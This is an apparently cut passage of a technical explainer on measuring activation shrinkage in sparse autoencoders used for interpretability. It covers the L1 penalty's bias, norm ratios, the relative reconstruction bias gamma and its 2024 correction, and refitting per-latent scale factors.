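# Measuring activation shrinkage in trained sparse autoencoders

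## Sparse autoencoders and why an L1 penalty lowers their activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs because explaining a network neuron by neuron works poorly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in activation space and the directions overlap slightly. If only a few concepts are present at a time, an SAE may be able to find these directions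 and measure how strongly each one is present.

The size of an activation matters because it can indicate how likely a concept is to be present. One SAE unit in the same study fires on text in Arabic script, and the share of tokens in that script rises from 25% where the unit is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Researchers also use activations to intervene on the model. To delete a unit's contribution, they subtract its activation times its direction from the model's state, so an activation that is too small leaves part of the concept in place. SAEs trained in the standard way do produce activations that are too small, because of the loss used to train them.

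### The network and its loss

At each token of a text, a given layer of a language model produces a vector of activations $x$ with $d$ entries. The SAE has a single hidden layer of $M$ units, called latents (many papers say "features"), and $M$ is usually much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues used $d = 512$ and trained SAEs with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents. The encoder computes the latents' activations:

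$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of weights and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, or biases. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A latent with activation zero is off for that input, and the latents that are on form the input's support. The decoder then adds up directions:

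$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a column of the decoder's weight matrix, a vector of length 1. Together these vectors make up the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise, on average over a very large sample of activations,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

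The squared error term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, penalizes the L1 norm of the ReLU outputs, which is the sum of their absolute values. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, this is just their sum. The L1 coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training will give up for a smaller sum.

The L1 penalty uses the sum of the activations as a substitute for the number of active latents, which is the quantity we want to keep small. Gradient descent can't minimise that number directly because it jumps by one when a latent switches on and is flat everywhere else, so there is no slope to follow. The sum does have a slope, and minimising it drives weak activations all the way to zero.

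If the decoder columns could have any length, training could make the L1 penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active. Multiplying one column by ten and dividing its latent's activations by ten cuts that latent's penalty to a tenth, and this rescaling can be repeated indefinitely. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) therefore follows Bricken and colleagues in fixing every decoder column at unit length. The problem predates work on language models, and *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) mentions the same ambiguity of scale and the same remedy. With unit-length columns, $f_i(x)$ is also the length of the vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction.

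Penalty coefficients can't be compared directly between papers that scale the squared error differently. Bricken and colleagues, like many others, average the squared error over the $d$ entries of the vector but leave the penalty as a sum. If $c$ is the coefficient in that convention, multiplying the whole loss by $d$ shows that it is equivalent to $\lambda = cd$ in the formula above. For a 512-dimensional vector, $c = 0.002$ is therefore equivalent to $\lambda = 1.024$.

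### One latent, worked through

Suppose the model represents a single concept. On a fraction $p$ of inputs the concept is present and $x = g\,u$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $g$ is the concept's true strength; on all other inputs $x = 0$. The SAE has one latent, its decoder direction is already correct, and the biases can be left out. If the latent outputs $a$ when the concept is present and zero otherwise, the average loss is

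$$p\left[\frac{(g-a)^2}{d} + c\,a\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $-2(g-a)/d + c = 0$, and therefore

$$a = g - \frac{cd}{2}$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the best available activation is zero. The frequency $p$ multiplies both terms and cancels, so the latent's output loses the same amount whether the concept appears in every tenth token or once in a million. The amount lost does not depend on $g$ either, but the fraction lost does. The output is the true strength times $1 - cd/(2g)$, a factor close to 1 for strong concepts and far below 1 for weak ones.

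An experiment on the small language model Pythia-70m used $c = 0.002$ and $d = 512$, which makes the constant $cd/2 = 0.512$.

| True strength $g$ | Activation at the optimum | Share of the true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.088 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 49% |
| 2 | 1.488 | 74% |
| 5 | 4.488 | 90% |
| 20 | 19.488 | 97% |

A concept weaker than 0.512 produces no activation. A concept of strength 1 produces an activation just under half that size, so trying to delete the concept by subtracting the latent's contribution would leave more than half of it in the model.

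Training settles on an activation below the correct one because the total loss is lower there. At strength 1, the correct activation reconstructs the input perfectly and has a loss of 0.00200, all of it penalty. An activation of 0.488 has a squared error of 0.00051 and a penalty of 0.00098, for a total of 0.00149, about a quarter less. The squared error is flat at its minimum while the penalty has the same slope everywhere, so a small first reduction in $a$ lowers the penalty and barely raises the error. Further reductions keep lowering the total until the two slopes match in magnitude. A penalty on the number of active latents would not cause this shrinkage, because it would be the same for any nonzero activation. The optimum would be either $g$ exactly or zero.

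The encoder can also carry out the subtraction with weights $u$ and bias $-cd/2$, because ReLU then returns $g - cd/2$ for every strength $g$ above the threshold and zero below it. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* states more generally that a rectified-linear unit with an encoding bias acts as a shrink function for positive values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the same shrinkage in the other convention with an example where $\lambda = 1$, the true value is 1, and the SAE reconstructs 1/2.

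In real dictionaries, directions overlap. If two latents are active together and their directions have cosine similarity $\rho$, the same calculation shows that each loses $(cd/2)/(1 + \rho)$. At $\rho = 0.5$ and the settings above, each loses 0.341 instead of 0.512, while latents that point partly against each other lose more than 0.512. A trained encoder also makes one linear pass over its input, so it only approximates the optimum for any particular input. The constant $cd/2$ is therefore best treated as the expected loss for a latent with little interference from its neighbours, and not all latents in a trained SAE are likely to match it.

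Statisticians have known this bias for decades from the Lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trace the bias to Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the Lasso and credit Wright and Sharkey (February 2024) with pointing it out in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey called it feature suppression, but "shrinkage" is now the common word for the systematic underestimation of latent activations that the sparsity penalty causes.

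### SAEs that keep the penalty off the sizes

In a standard SAE, the encoder outputs one number per latent, which determines both whether the latent is on and how much it contributes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the L1 penalty is needed to select which latents are on, but only does harm when estimating their sizes. Their Gated SAE therefore uses separate paths for selection and size estimation, and applies the penalty only to the selection path. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on squared error alone, with no penalty. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, contrasts the two approaches on a toy model with known directions, where the L1 loss inherits the Lasso's bias and TopK training gives no incentive to shrink magnitudes.

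Both designs are useful as controls. If a proposed measure of shrinkage shows equally large effects in an ordinary L1 SAE and a TopK SAE, it probably reflects something other than the penalty.

### Measures of fidelity

The simplest measure of how well an SAE reconstructs its input is the mean squared error (MSE) between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Raw MSE depends on the length of the activation vectors, which varies between layers and models, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. One minus that ratio is the explained variance. MSE is hard to interpret without L0, the average number of latents active on an input, because an SAE can lower its error by activating more latents.

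A small error in $\hat{x}$ can greatly worsen the language model's predictions if it falls in a direction that the model relies on. So researchers also run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at the SAE's layer and record the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of that loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among.

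Loss recovered puts the result on a scale from the worst case to the best:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

The three $CE$ values are the language model's losses with the reconstruction, with the original activation, and with a vector of zeros in place of the activation. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

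Replacing a layer's activations with zeros, known as zero ablation, is a very lenient baseline. In an invented but plausible example, the loss is 3.0 originally, 10.0 with zeros, and 3.35 with the SAE. Loss recovered is 95%, yet perplexity has risen from 20 to 28.5. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss when they substituted its output into GPT-4, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Bricken and colleagues, whose SAEs reconstructed an MLP layer (the feed-forward part of a transformer block), called removing that layer a possibly "especially bad baseline" and treated their own percentages as overestimates. They also mentioned informal experiments in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP scored similarly well. A gain of one percentage point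 in loss recovered can therefore be a substantial improvement, and a score in the high nineties is weak evidence that little is missing.

### The missing reference

Correcting shrinkage should improve all of these fidelity scores, but shrinkage is not the only possible cause of a poor score. The SAE may have left a necessary latent inactive, or its dictionary may lack the right direction, and MSE does not distinguish these errors from activations that are too small.

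The one-latent calculation could separate them because $g$ was given, but nobody knows $g$ in a language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call the lack of ground-truth knowledge about a language model's features a key obstacle to improving SAEs, so they generate artificial activations from 16,384 known directions with known strengths. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) likewise holds that the true quality of an SAE can be computed only on synthetic models. Bricken and colleagues relied on toy models early in their work for the same reason.

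A latent may not have a true strength against which to measure shrinkage. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained on synthetic vectors built from 3,200 known directions, with the dictionary width and target L0 set to the correct values. Three of the four designs reached an explained variance of 0.67 to 0.73 but recovered almost none of the directions, though a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one setting. If a latent matches no real direction, its activation is "too small" only in the sense that a larger one would improve the reconstruction, given the rest of the dictionary.

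Measuring shrinkage in a trained SAE on a real model therefore requires a stand-in for the true strength. One option is the length of the input vector, which is available for every input and which a shrunken reconstruction should fall short of. Another is the activation that would minimise squared error with the dictionary held fixed, found either through a single multiplier per latent or separately on every input. The choice affects the measured shrinkage. Suppose an input contains one concept of strength $g$, which the SAE outputs exactly, and a second of strength $h$, for which it has no latent. If the two directions have a cosine of $\rho > 0$, the activation that minimises squared error is $g + \rho h$, so the first concept's latent will look shrunken even though its activation is accurate.

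## Comparing the size of the reconstruction with the size of the input

If an SAE's activations are too small, the vectors that its decoder adds together are too short, and their sum usually is too. A simple test for shrinkage is to compare the length of the reconstruction with the length of the input. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) did this for SAEs trained on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the inputs. Wright and Sharkey called the ratio of these lengths a proxy for shrinkage, but it is a loose one because it also falls when an SAE misses part of its input. A later measure, the relative reconstruction bias γ, separates the two causes, although it has limitations too.

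### The norm ratio and its variants

Wright and Sharkey divide the length of the SAE's output by the length of its input on each token, then average over tokens:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a large sample of inputs. Their name for this is the L2 ratio, and "norm ratio" means the same thing. Another version averages before dividing, and uses squared lengths:

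$$R_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert_2^2}}$$

The mean squared length of a set of vectors is often called their energy, so $R_{\text{rms}}$ is the square root of an energy ratio. $R_{\text{rms}}$ is easier to relate to the squared error because both use averages of squares.

The two versions can give very different values. Suppose that six concepts with true strengths 0.4, 0.6, 1, 2, 5 and 20 are equally common and never occur together. Suppose also that each activation falls 0.512 short of the true strength, or is zero if the strength is below 0.512, as in the one-latent calculation with the Pythia-70m settings. A concept then keeps 54% of its strength on average, so $R_{\text{mean}}$, which weights all tokens equally, is 0.54. $R_{\text{rms}}$ is 0.967 because it weights each token by its squared length, and the concept of strength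 20, which keeps 97% of its strength, accounts for 93% of the total squared length of the inputs. A reported norm ratio of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

Averaging the ratios can also mislead, because a few tokens with very short input vectors can raise $R_{\text{mean}}$ enough to hide shrinkage on the other tokens. The denominator is tiny for these inputs, so the ratio can be very large even if the SAE outputs little more than its decoder bias.

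*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a "feature shrinkage ratio" that compares L1 norms (sums of absolute values) and treats a ratio of 1 as meaning that the signal is preserved. Unlike length, the L1 norm depends on the coordinate axes. If $x = (1, 0)$ and $\hat{x} = (0.6, 0.6)$, the reconstruction is 15% shorter than the input, but its L1 norm is 20% larger. An SAE whose errors spread over many coordinates could therefore have a ratio above 1 even though its reconstructions are too short.

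The same paper also logs the average activation per active latent, which has no obvious target and depends on the length of the decoder columns. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns about this ambiguity of scale and asks researchers to record decoder norms, input centring and input normalisation when they compare SAEs. The ambiguity does not affect $\hat{x}$, so ratios between whole vectors avoid it, but centring can change these ratios a great deal.

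### How the decoder bias hides shrinkage

The L1 penalty does not apply to the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction. If a layer's activation vectors share a large common component, the bias can supply most of the reconstruction's length, and the norm ratio will stay close to 1 even when the latents are badly shrunken.

Suppose the inputs have an energy of 100, of which 80 comes from a constant vector and 20 from a varying part perpendicular to it. The decoder bias reproduces the constant vector exactly, and the latents reproduce the varying part at half its size. Halving a vector quarters its energy, so the reconstruction has an energy of 80 + 5 = 85 and $R_{\text{rms}}$ is 0.922. This ratio suggests a shrinkage of about 8%, even though the varying part has shrunk by 50%.

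The obvious repair is to subtract the bias from both vectors before comparing them:

$$R_{\text{centred}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2}}$$

In the example this gives the correct answer, 0.5. Wright and Sharkey leave the bias in, so their ratios may understate how much the latents themselves have shrunk.

Subtracting the bias is not a complete fix, because training can use the bias to do part of a latent's work. The earlier one-latent calculation ignored biases. Let the concept have strength $g$ and be present on a fraction $p$ of inputs, let $a$ be the latent's activation when it is, and let the decoder bias be $\beta u$, pointing along the concept's direction. The average loss becomes

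$$p\left[\frac{(g - a - \beta)^2}{d} + c\,a\right] + (1-p)\,\frac{\beta^2}{d}$$

and setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{cd}{2}, \qquad a = g - \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot\frac{cd}{2}$$

The bias is not penalized, so at the optimum it supplies a little of the concept on every input, and the latent's activation falls to match. For a rare concept the effect is negligible. For a concept of strength 2 that is present on half of all inputs, with $cd/2 = 0.512$, the bias is 0.512 and the activation is 0.976. On inputs that contain the concept, the reconstruction is 1.488, or 74% of the true strength. Subtracting the bias from both the reconstruction and the true strength gives a ratio of 66%. The latent's activation is only 49% of the true strength, so both length comparisons understate the shrinkage when a latent is active this often.

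### Why the ratio falls below 1 without a penalty

The decoder bias makes shrinkage look smaller than it is, but reconstruction error has the opposite effect. To see this, take an SAE whose reconstructions already have the best overall scale, so that multiplying all of them by any common factor $s$ other than 1 would raise the squared error. The error as a function of $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s\hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 = s^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 - 2s\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x] + \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

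where $\hat{x}\cdot x$ is the dot product of the two vectors. If the minimum is at $s = 1$, the derivative there is zero, and so $\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]$. Substituting this back into the error at $s = 1$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

This is Pythagoras' theorem applied to averages. At the best scale, the error is on average perpendicular to the reconstruction, which makes the input the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle and therefore its longest side. An imperfect SAE with no shrinkage at all must have $R_{\text{rms}}$ below 1, by an amount that depends only on its error:

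| Squared error as a share of input energy | $R_{\text{rms}}$ with no scale error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0.975 |
| 10% | 0.949 |
| 20% | 0.894 |
| 40% | 0.775 |

The share in the left column equals the unexplained variance only if the inputs have a mean of zero. A large mean adds to the input energy and makes the share smaller.

The norm ratio is therefore misleading for a control such as a TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. If that SAE leaves a fifth of the input energy unexplained, its norm ratio will be near 0.89, and someone who took the ratio as a measure of shrinkage would conclude that the penalty had caused 11% shrinkage. When Wright and Sharkey fine-tuned their SAEs without the penalty, the ratio moved closer to 1 but still fell short in the first five layers. They suggested that features missing from the encoder might be partly responsible. A gap is expected there,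 since good scaling cannot bring the ratio to 1 while the SAE still makes errors.

### Relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a measure of the scale error alone. The relative reconstruction bias γ is the number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to minimise their squared error:

$$\gamma = \underset{\gamma'}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{\hat{x}}{\gamma'} - x \right\rVert_2^2$$

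If γ is 0.85, the reconstructions are 85% of the size that would fit the inputs best. A value of 1 means no overall rescaling would improve the fit, and values below 1 indicate shrinkage.

No search is necessary to find γ. Write $s$ for $1/\gamma'$, and the expression becomes the quadratic in $s$ from the previous derivation. Its derivative, $2s\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]$, is zero at $s = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x] / \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. Taking the reciprocal,

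$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

Training code seldom logs the average dot product, but expanding the squared error expresses it through quantities that the code often does log:

$$\gamma = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2}$$

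Someone with old training logs can therefore compute γ without rerunning the SAE if the logs include the error and the energies of the input and the reconstruction. All three must use the same scaling, so if the code divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, it must divide the energies by that number too.

The norm ratio and γ differ by a factor that depends on direction. Define the overall cosine between reconstruction and input as

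$$C = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert_2^2}}$$

Multiplying this by the formula for γ cancels the dot product and leaves

$$R_{\text{rms}} = \gamma\, C$$

Multiplying every reconstruction by a positive constant multiplies γ by the same constant and does not affect $C$, so γ isolates the overall scale error.

Suppose the inputs have an energy of 100, and an SAE with the best overall scale has a mean squared error of 20. The reconstructions then have an energy of 80, and the average dot product is also 80. The norm ratio is $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.894$, while γ is 80/80 = 1. Multiplying every reconstruction by 0.85 lowers their energy to 0.7225 × 80 = 57.8 and the dot product to 68. The norm ratio falls to 0.760, and γ falls to 57.8/68 = 0.85, which is exactly the scaling factor. The cosine stays at 0.894.

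In this example, a uniform 15% shrinkage raises the squared error only from 20 to 100 − 136 + 57.8 = 21.8, so it accounts for 8% of the final error. The effect is small because the added error grows with the square of the scale mistake near the best scale. MSE is therefore a poor detector of moderate shrinkage, and a small improvement in MSE after rescaling doesn't show that the activations were nearly right.

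The norm ratio cannot tell apart SAEs that have very different faults. All of the following have inputs with an energy of 100 and a norm ratio of 0.760:

| SAE | $\gamma$ | $C$ | Mean squared error | Error after the best overall rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor directions, correct scale | 1 | 0.760 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| The worked example | 0.85 | 0.894 | 21.8 | 20 |
| Perfect directions, too small | 0.76 | 1 | 5.8 | 0 |

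Rescaling would do nothing for the SAE in the top row and would fix the one in the bottom row completely.

For an SAE whose training has converged, γ also follows from the training loss. Multiplying the encoder's weights and bias by a positive factor multiplies every activation by that factor, because ReLU is linear apart from its kink at zero. At a minimum of the loss, a small change in this factor cannot lower the loss, and neither can a small change in the decoder bias, whose effect on the activations the encoder bias can cancel. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

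$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i f_i(x)}$$

with λ in the convention where the loss sums the squared error over dimensions. Without a penalty λ is zero and γ is 1, however large the reconstruction error. With an L1 penalty and any active latents, γ is below 1. For a single latent and no biases, the formula reduces to $a/(a + \lambda/2)$, which equals $a/g$, the share of the concept's strength that the latent reports. The same argument puts a converged Gated SAE at 1, since its penalty does not act on the path that sets activation sizes, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues did measure values close to 1 for theirs.

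So γ gives the correct result on the penalty-free controls where the norm ratio fails. But like the norm ratio, it is distorted by the decoder bias, because a larger bias adds to the energy of the reconstruction while the penalty term in the denominator stays the same. In the example with a constant energy of 80 and latents at half size, γ is 85/90 = 0.944 with the bias included and 0.5 with the bias subtracted from both vectors. To measure shrinkage in the latents, it is better to compute γ on $\hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}}$ and $x - b_{\text{dec}}$.

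### The April 2024 correction

The published formula for γ was at first wrong, and the discussion that corrected it also raised the question of what such a measure can show. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that the formula did not solve the minimisation problem that was supposed to define it. That formula was

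$$\gamma_{\text{first}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2}}$$

Marks tested the formula on a one-dimensional input of 1 with a reconstruction of 1/2. The answer should be 1/2, but it gives $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577.

The mistake came from using the Pythagorean identity with the wrong error. The identity holds for the rescaled reconstruction $\hat{x}/\gamma$, so the error in the denominator should be the one that remains after rescaling. The published formula has the error of the original reconstruction there instead, and Rajamanoharan acknowledged that the derivation had mixed up the two. Expanding that error shows how much difference this makes:

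$$\gamma_{\text{first}} = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2 - \gamma}}$$

The first formula gives 0.951 for a true γ of 0.95, 0.860 for 0.85, and 0.577 for 0.5. It understates shrinkage whenever γ is below 1, but only slightly when γ is near 1, and it is exact when γ equals 1. It could therefore still distinguish Gated SAEs from ordinary ones. Rajamanoharan posted corrected equations and a revised plot, and reported that the overall conclusion had not changed.

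There was a further problem with the definition itself. The first version had defined γ as the multiple of the input that comes closest to the reconstruction, which means projecting the reconstruction onto the input. Marks derived a formula for that quantity, and Arthur Conmy, one of the paper's authors, amended it to use a ratio of averages:

$$\gamma_{\text{proj}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert_2^2}$$

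Marks pointed out an error in the paper, which had assumed that the reciprocal of this number was the best factor by which to multiply the reconstruction. The counterexample uses two vectors that are almost perpendicular. If both have length 1 and the angle between them is 85 degrees, the best factor by which to multiply one to approximate the other is 0.087. The reciprocal, about 11.5, is far too large.

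Projecting the reconstruction onto the input gives misleading results even for a decent SAE. In the worked example with the correct scale, it gives 80/100 = 0.8, as if the SAE had shrunk its reconstructions by a fifth. In general $\gamma_{\text{proj}} = \gamma C^2$, so errors of direction lower it more than they lower the norm ratio, $\gamma C$. Rajamanoharan said they had intended the definition that divides the reconstruction by γ and compares the result with the input, and the corrected equations use that definition.

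Marks then wondered whether a more general problem made him less convinced that "the usual measures of feature shrinkage are capturing a real thing". Whenever two vectors have the same length and point in different directions, shortening either one brings it closer to the other. An SAE's reconstructions always point at least slightly the wrong way, so some shortening always reduces the error, whether or not training included a penalty.

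Rohin Shah, another author, answered that this effect was the main reason for inventing γ instead of dividing the average length of the reconstruction by that of the input. He expected that ratio to be below 1 for Gated SAEs. The algebra supports this, because a reconstruction with an error in direction is shorter than the input even when it is scaled as well as possible. Since γ compares the actual reconstruction with this best-scaled one, it differs from 1 only if there is a further error in scale.

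This does not fully resolve Marks's doubt, because the scale that minimizes squared error may differ from the scale at which latent activations match the true strengths of their concepts. An accurate latent can look shrunken when the SAE has no latent for an overlapping concept. If both concepts have strength 1 and their directions have a cosine of 0.2, the reconstruction has a squared length of 1 and a dot product with the input of 1.2, so γ is 0.833 even though no activation is too small. This effect may partly explain a low γ in an SAE with many missing latents. The comparison with an SAE trained without a penalty is still useful here, because that SAE's activations will have grown to compensate for its own missing concepts and its γ will be 1.

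O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) later adopted the corrected definition in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, a study of SAEs trained on medical text. They call an SAE with γ equal to 1 unbiased. Given the example above, this is best read as a claim about the overall size of its reconstructions.

### Where γ gives the wrong impression

Because γ is a ratio of energies, inputs with large norms dominate it. If one token in a hundred has an activation vector thirty times as long as the others, it supplies about 90% of the energy. If the SAE reconstructs that token perfectly and shrinks every other input by 30%, γ is 0.979. Strong latents dominate γ in the same way. For the six concepts with strengths from 0.4 to 20, γ is 0.968, although the average concept keeps only 54% of its strength.

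The concept of strength 0.4 in that example has no influence on γ, because its latent never activates and so adds nothing to the energy of the reconstruction or to the dot product. A penalty strong enough to shrink a concept's activation to zero therefore removes that concept from the measurement, even though this is the most extreme shrinkage possible.

Heavy-tailed norms are common in practice. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) describe them in the residual stream, the running sum to which each part of a transformer adds its output. They trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-8B, and sorted tokens into quarters by the norm of the centred input. In the top quarter, the reconstructions had 9.5 times the norm of the inputs and the explained variance was −184. The aggregate explained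 variance was still 0.770, about the same as for SAEs without this fault.

Those two figures can't both come from one pooled sum of squared errors, since such large errors on a quarter of the tokens would dominate the sum. The method of aggregation must be masking the failure. The SAE had no L1 penalty either, so the overshoot isn't evidence about shrinkage, but a pooled γ computed on the same tokens would mostly reflect that overshoot. An SAE with a different encoder, which scores latents mainly by the direction of the input, reconstructed these tokens at 0.55 times their norm. It seems sensible to compute γ separately for each quarter of the norm distribution and check whether the values agree. O'Neill and colleagues take a related precaution in their analysis of SAE errors by using only tokens beyond a fixed position in each text. This would also help with γ if the extreme norms occur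 near the start.

A γ above 1 means that the reconstructions are too long to minimise the error, though they may be no longer than the inputs. For example, an SAE whose reconstructions have exactly the energy of the inputs, but an overall cosine of 0.894, has a γ of 1.118. If γ is above 2, the error is larger than it would be if the SAE output zeros. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list several ordinary L1 SAEs with γ above 1, mostly ones in which few latents were still alive. The formula for a converged L1 SAE rules out such values on its training data, so they probably indicate that training had gone wrong or had not finished, or that the evaluation data differed from the training data. They don't show that the L1 penalty caused no shrinkage.

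Latents that activate when they shouldn't can push γ up and hide real shrinkage. Suppose an SAE reconstructs an input of energy 100 at 0.85 of its size, giving a γ of 0.85. Spurious latents then add vectors perpendicular to the input, with a total energy of 12.75. The reconstruction's energy rises from 72.25 to 85, but its dot product with the input is still 85, so γ rises to 1.

Errors in the activation sizes of legitimate latents can also cancel. Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions and equal energy, and the SAE outputs the first latent's activations at 0.5 times their proper size and the second's at 1.207 times. If each latent should contribute an energy of 1, the reconstruction has an energy of 0.25 + 1.457 = 1.707, and its dot product with the input is 0.5 + 1.207 = 1.707. Hence γ is 1, and no overall rescaling can reduce the error. The error is still 15% of the input energy,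 all of it from activations of the wrong size. Multiplying the first latent's activations by 2 and dividing the second's by 1.207 would remove it.

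## Refitting one scale factor per latent with the dictionary frozen

Errors in different latents can cancel in γ, so finding them requires a separate correction for each latent. Wright and Sharkey proposed a simple one. They freeze a trained SAE and insert a multiplier $s_i$, called a scale factor, between each latent's activation and its decoder direction:

$$\hat{x}_s = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i f_i(x)\, u_i$$

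With the dictionary frozen, the refit finds the scale factors, one per latent, that minimise the squared error with no sparsity penalty. A fitted factor of 1.25 means that the latent's original activations were 80% of the values that fit the data best. The encoder does not change, so each latent fires on the same tokens as before.

Statisticians correct the Lasso similarly, by letting it select the variables and then rerunning the regression on those variables without the penalty. In an SAE, though, every input is a separate regression with its own activations, and each latent's scale factor has to be the same for all inputs.

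### Solving for the scale factors

The squared error is a quadratic function of the factors, so its minimum has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each factor to zero gives one equation per latent:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]\,(u_i\cdot u_j)\, s_j = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i\, u_i\cdot(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big]$$

For an SAE with 2,048 latents, the coefficients on the left form a matrix of about 4.2 million numbers, which is small enough for a computer to solve the equations directly. Gradient descent is more practical for much wider SAEs, and Wright and Sharkey used it for their small SAEs too. A latent that never fires has only zeros in its equation, so the data cannot determine its scale factor.

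If latent $i$ were the only one, the equations would reduce to

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f_i\, u_i\cdot(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big]}{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]}$$

Another latent $j$ affects the joint solution for latent $i$ only if the two sometimes fire together and their directions are not perpendicular. In that case, some of the input along $u_i$ belongs to latent $j$, but the one-latent formula assigns all of it to latent $i$. Subtracting the other latents' contributions at their trained sizes before applying the formula partly corrects this, but it doesn't give the joint solution because those contributions are themselves too small.

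Suppose two latents always fire together, both of their concepts have strength 2, and the penalty constant $cd/2$ is 0.512. The three calculations then give these factors:

| Cosine between directions | Activation after training | Factor from the one-latent formula | Factor with the other latent at its trained size | Joint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.659 | 1.81 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 1.488 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
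| −0.5 | 0.976 | 1.02 | 1.52 | 2.05 |

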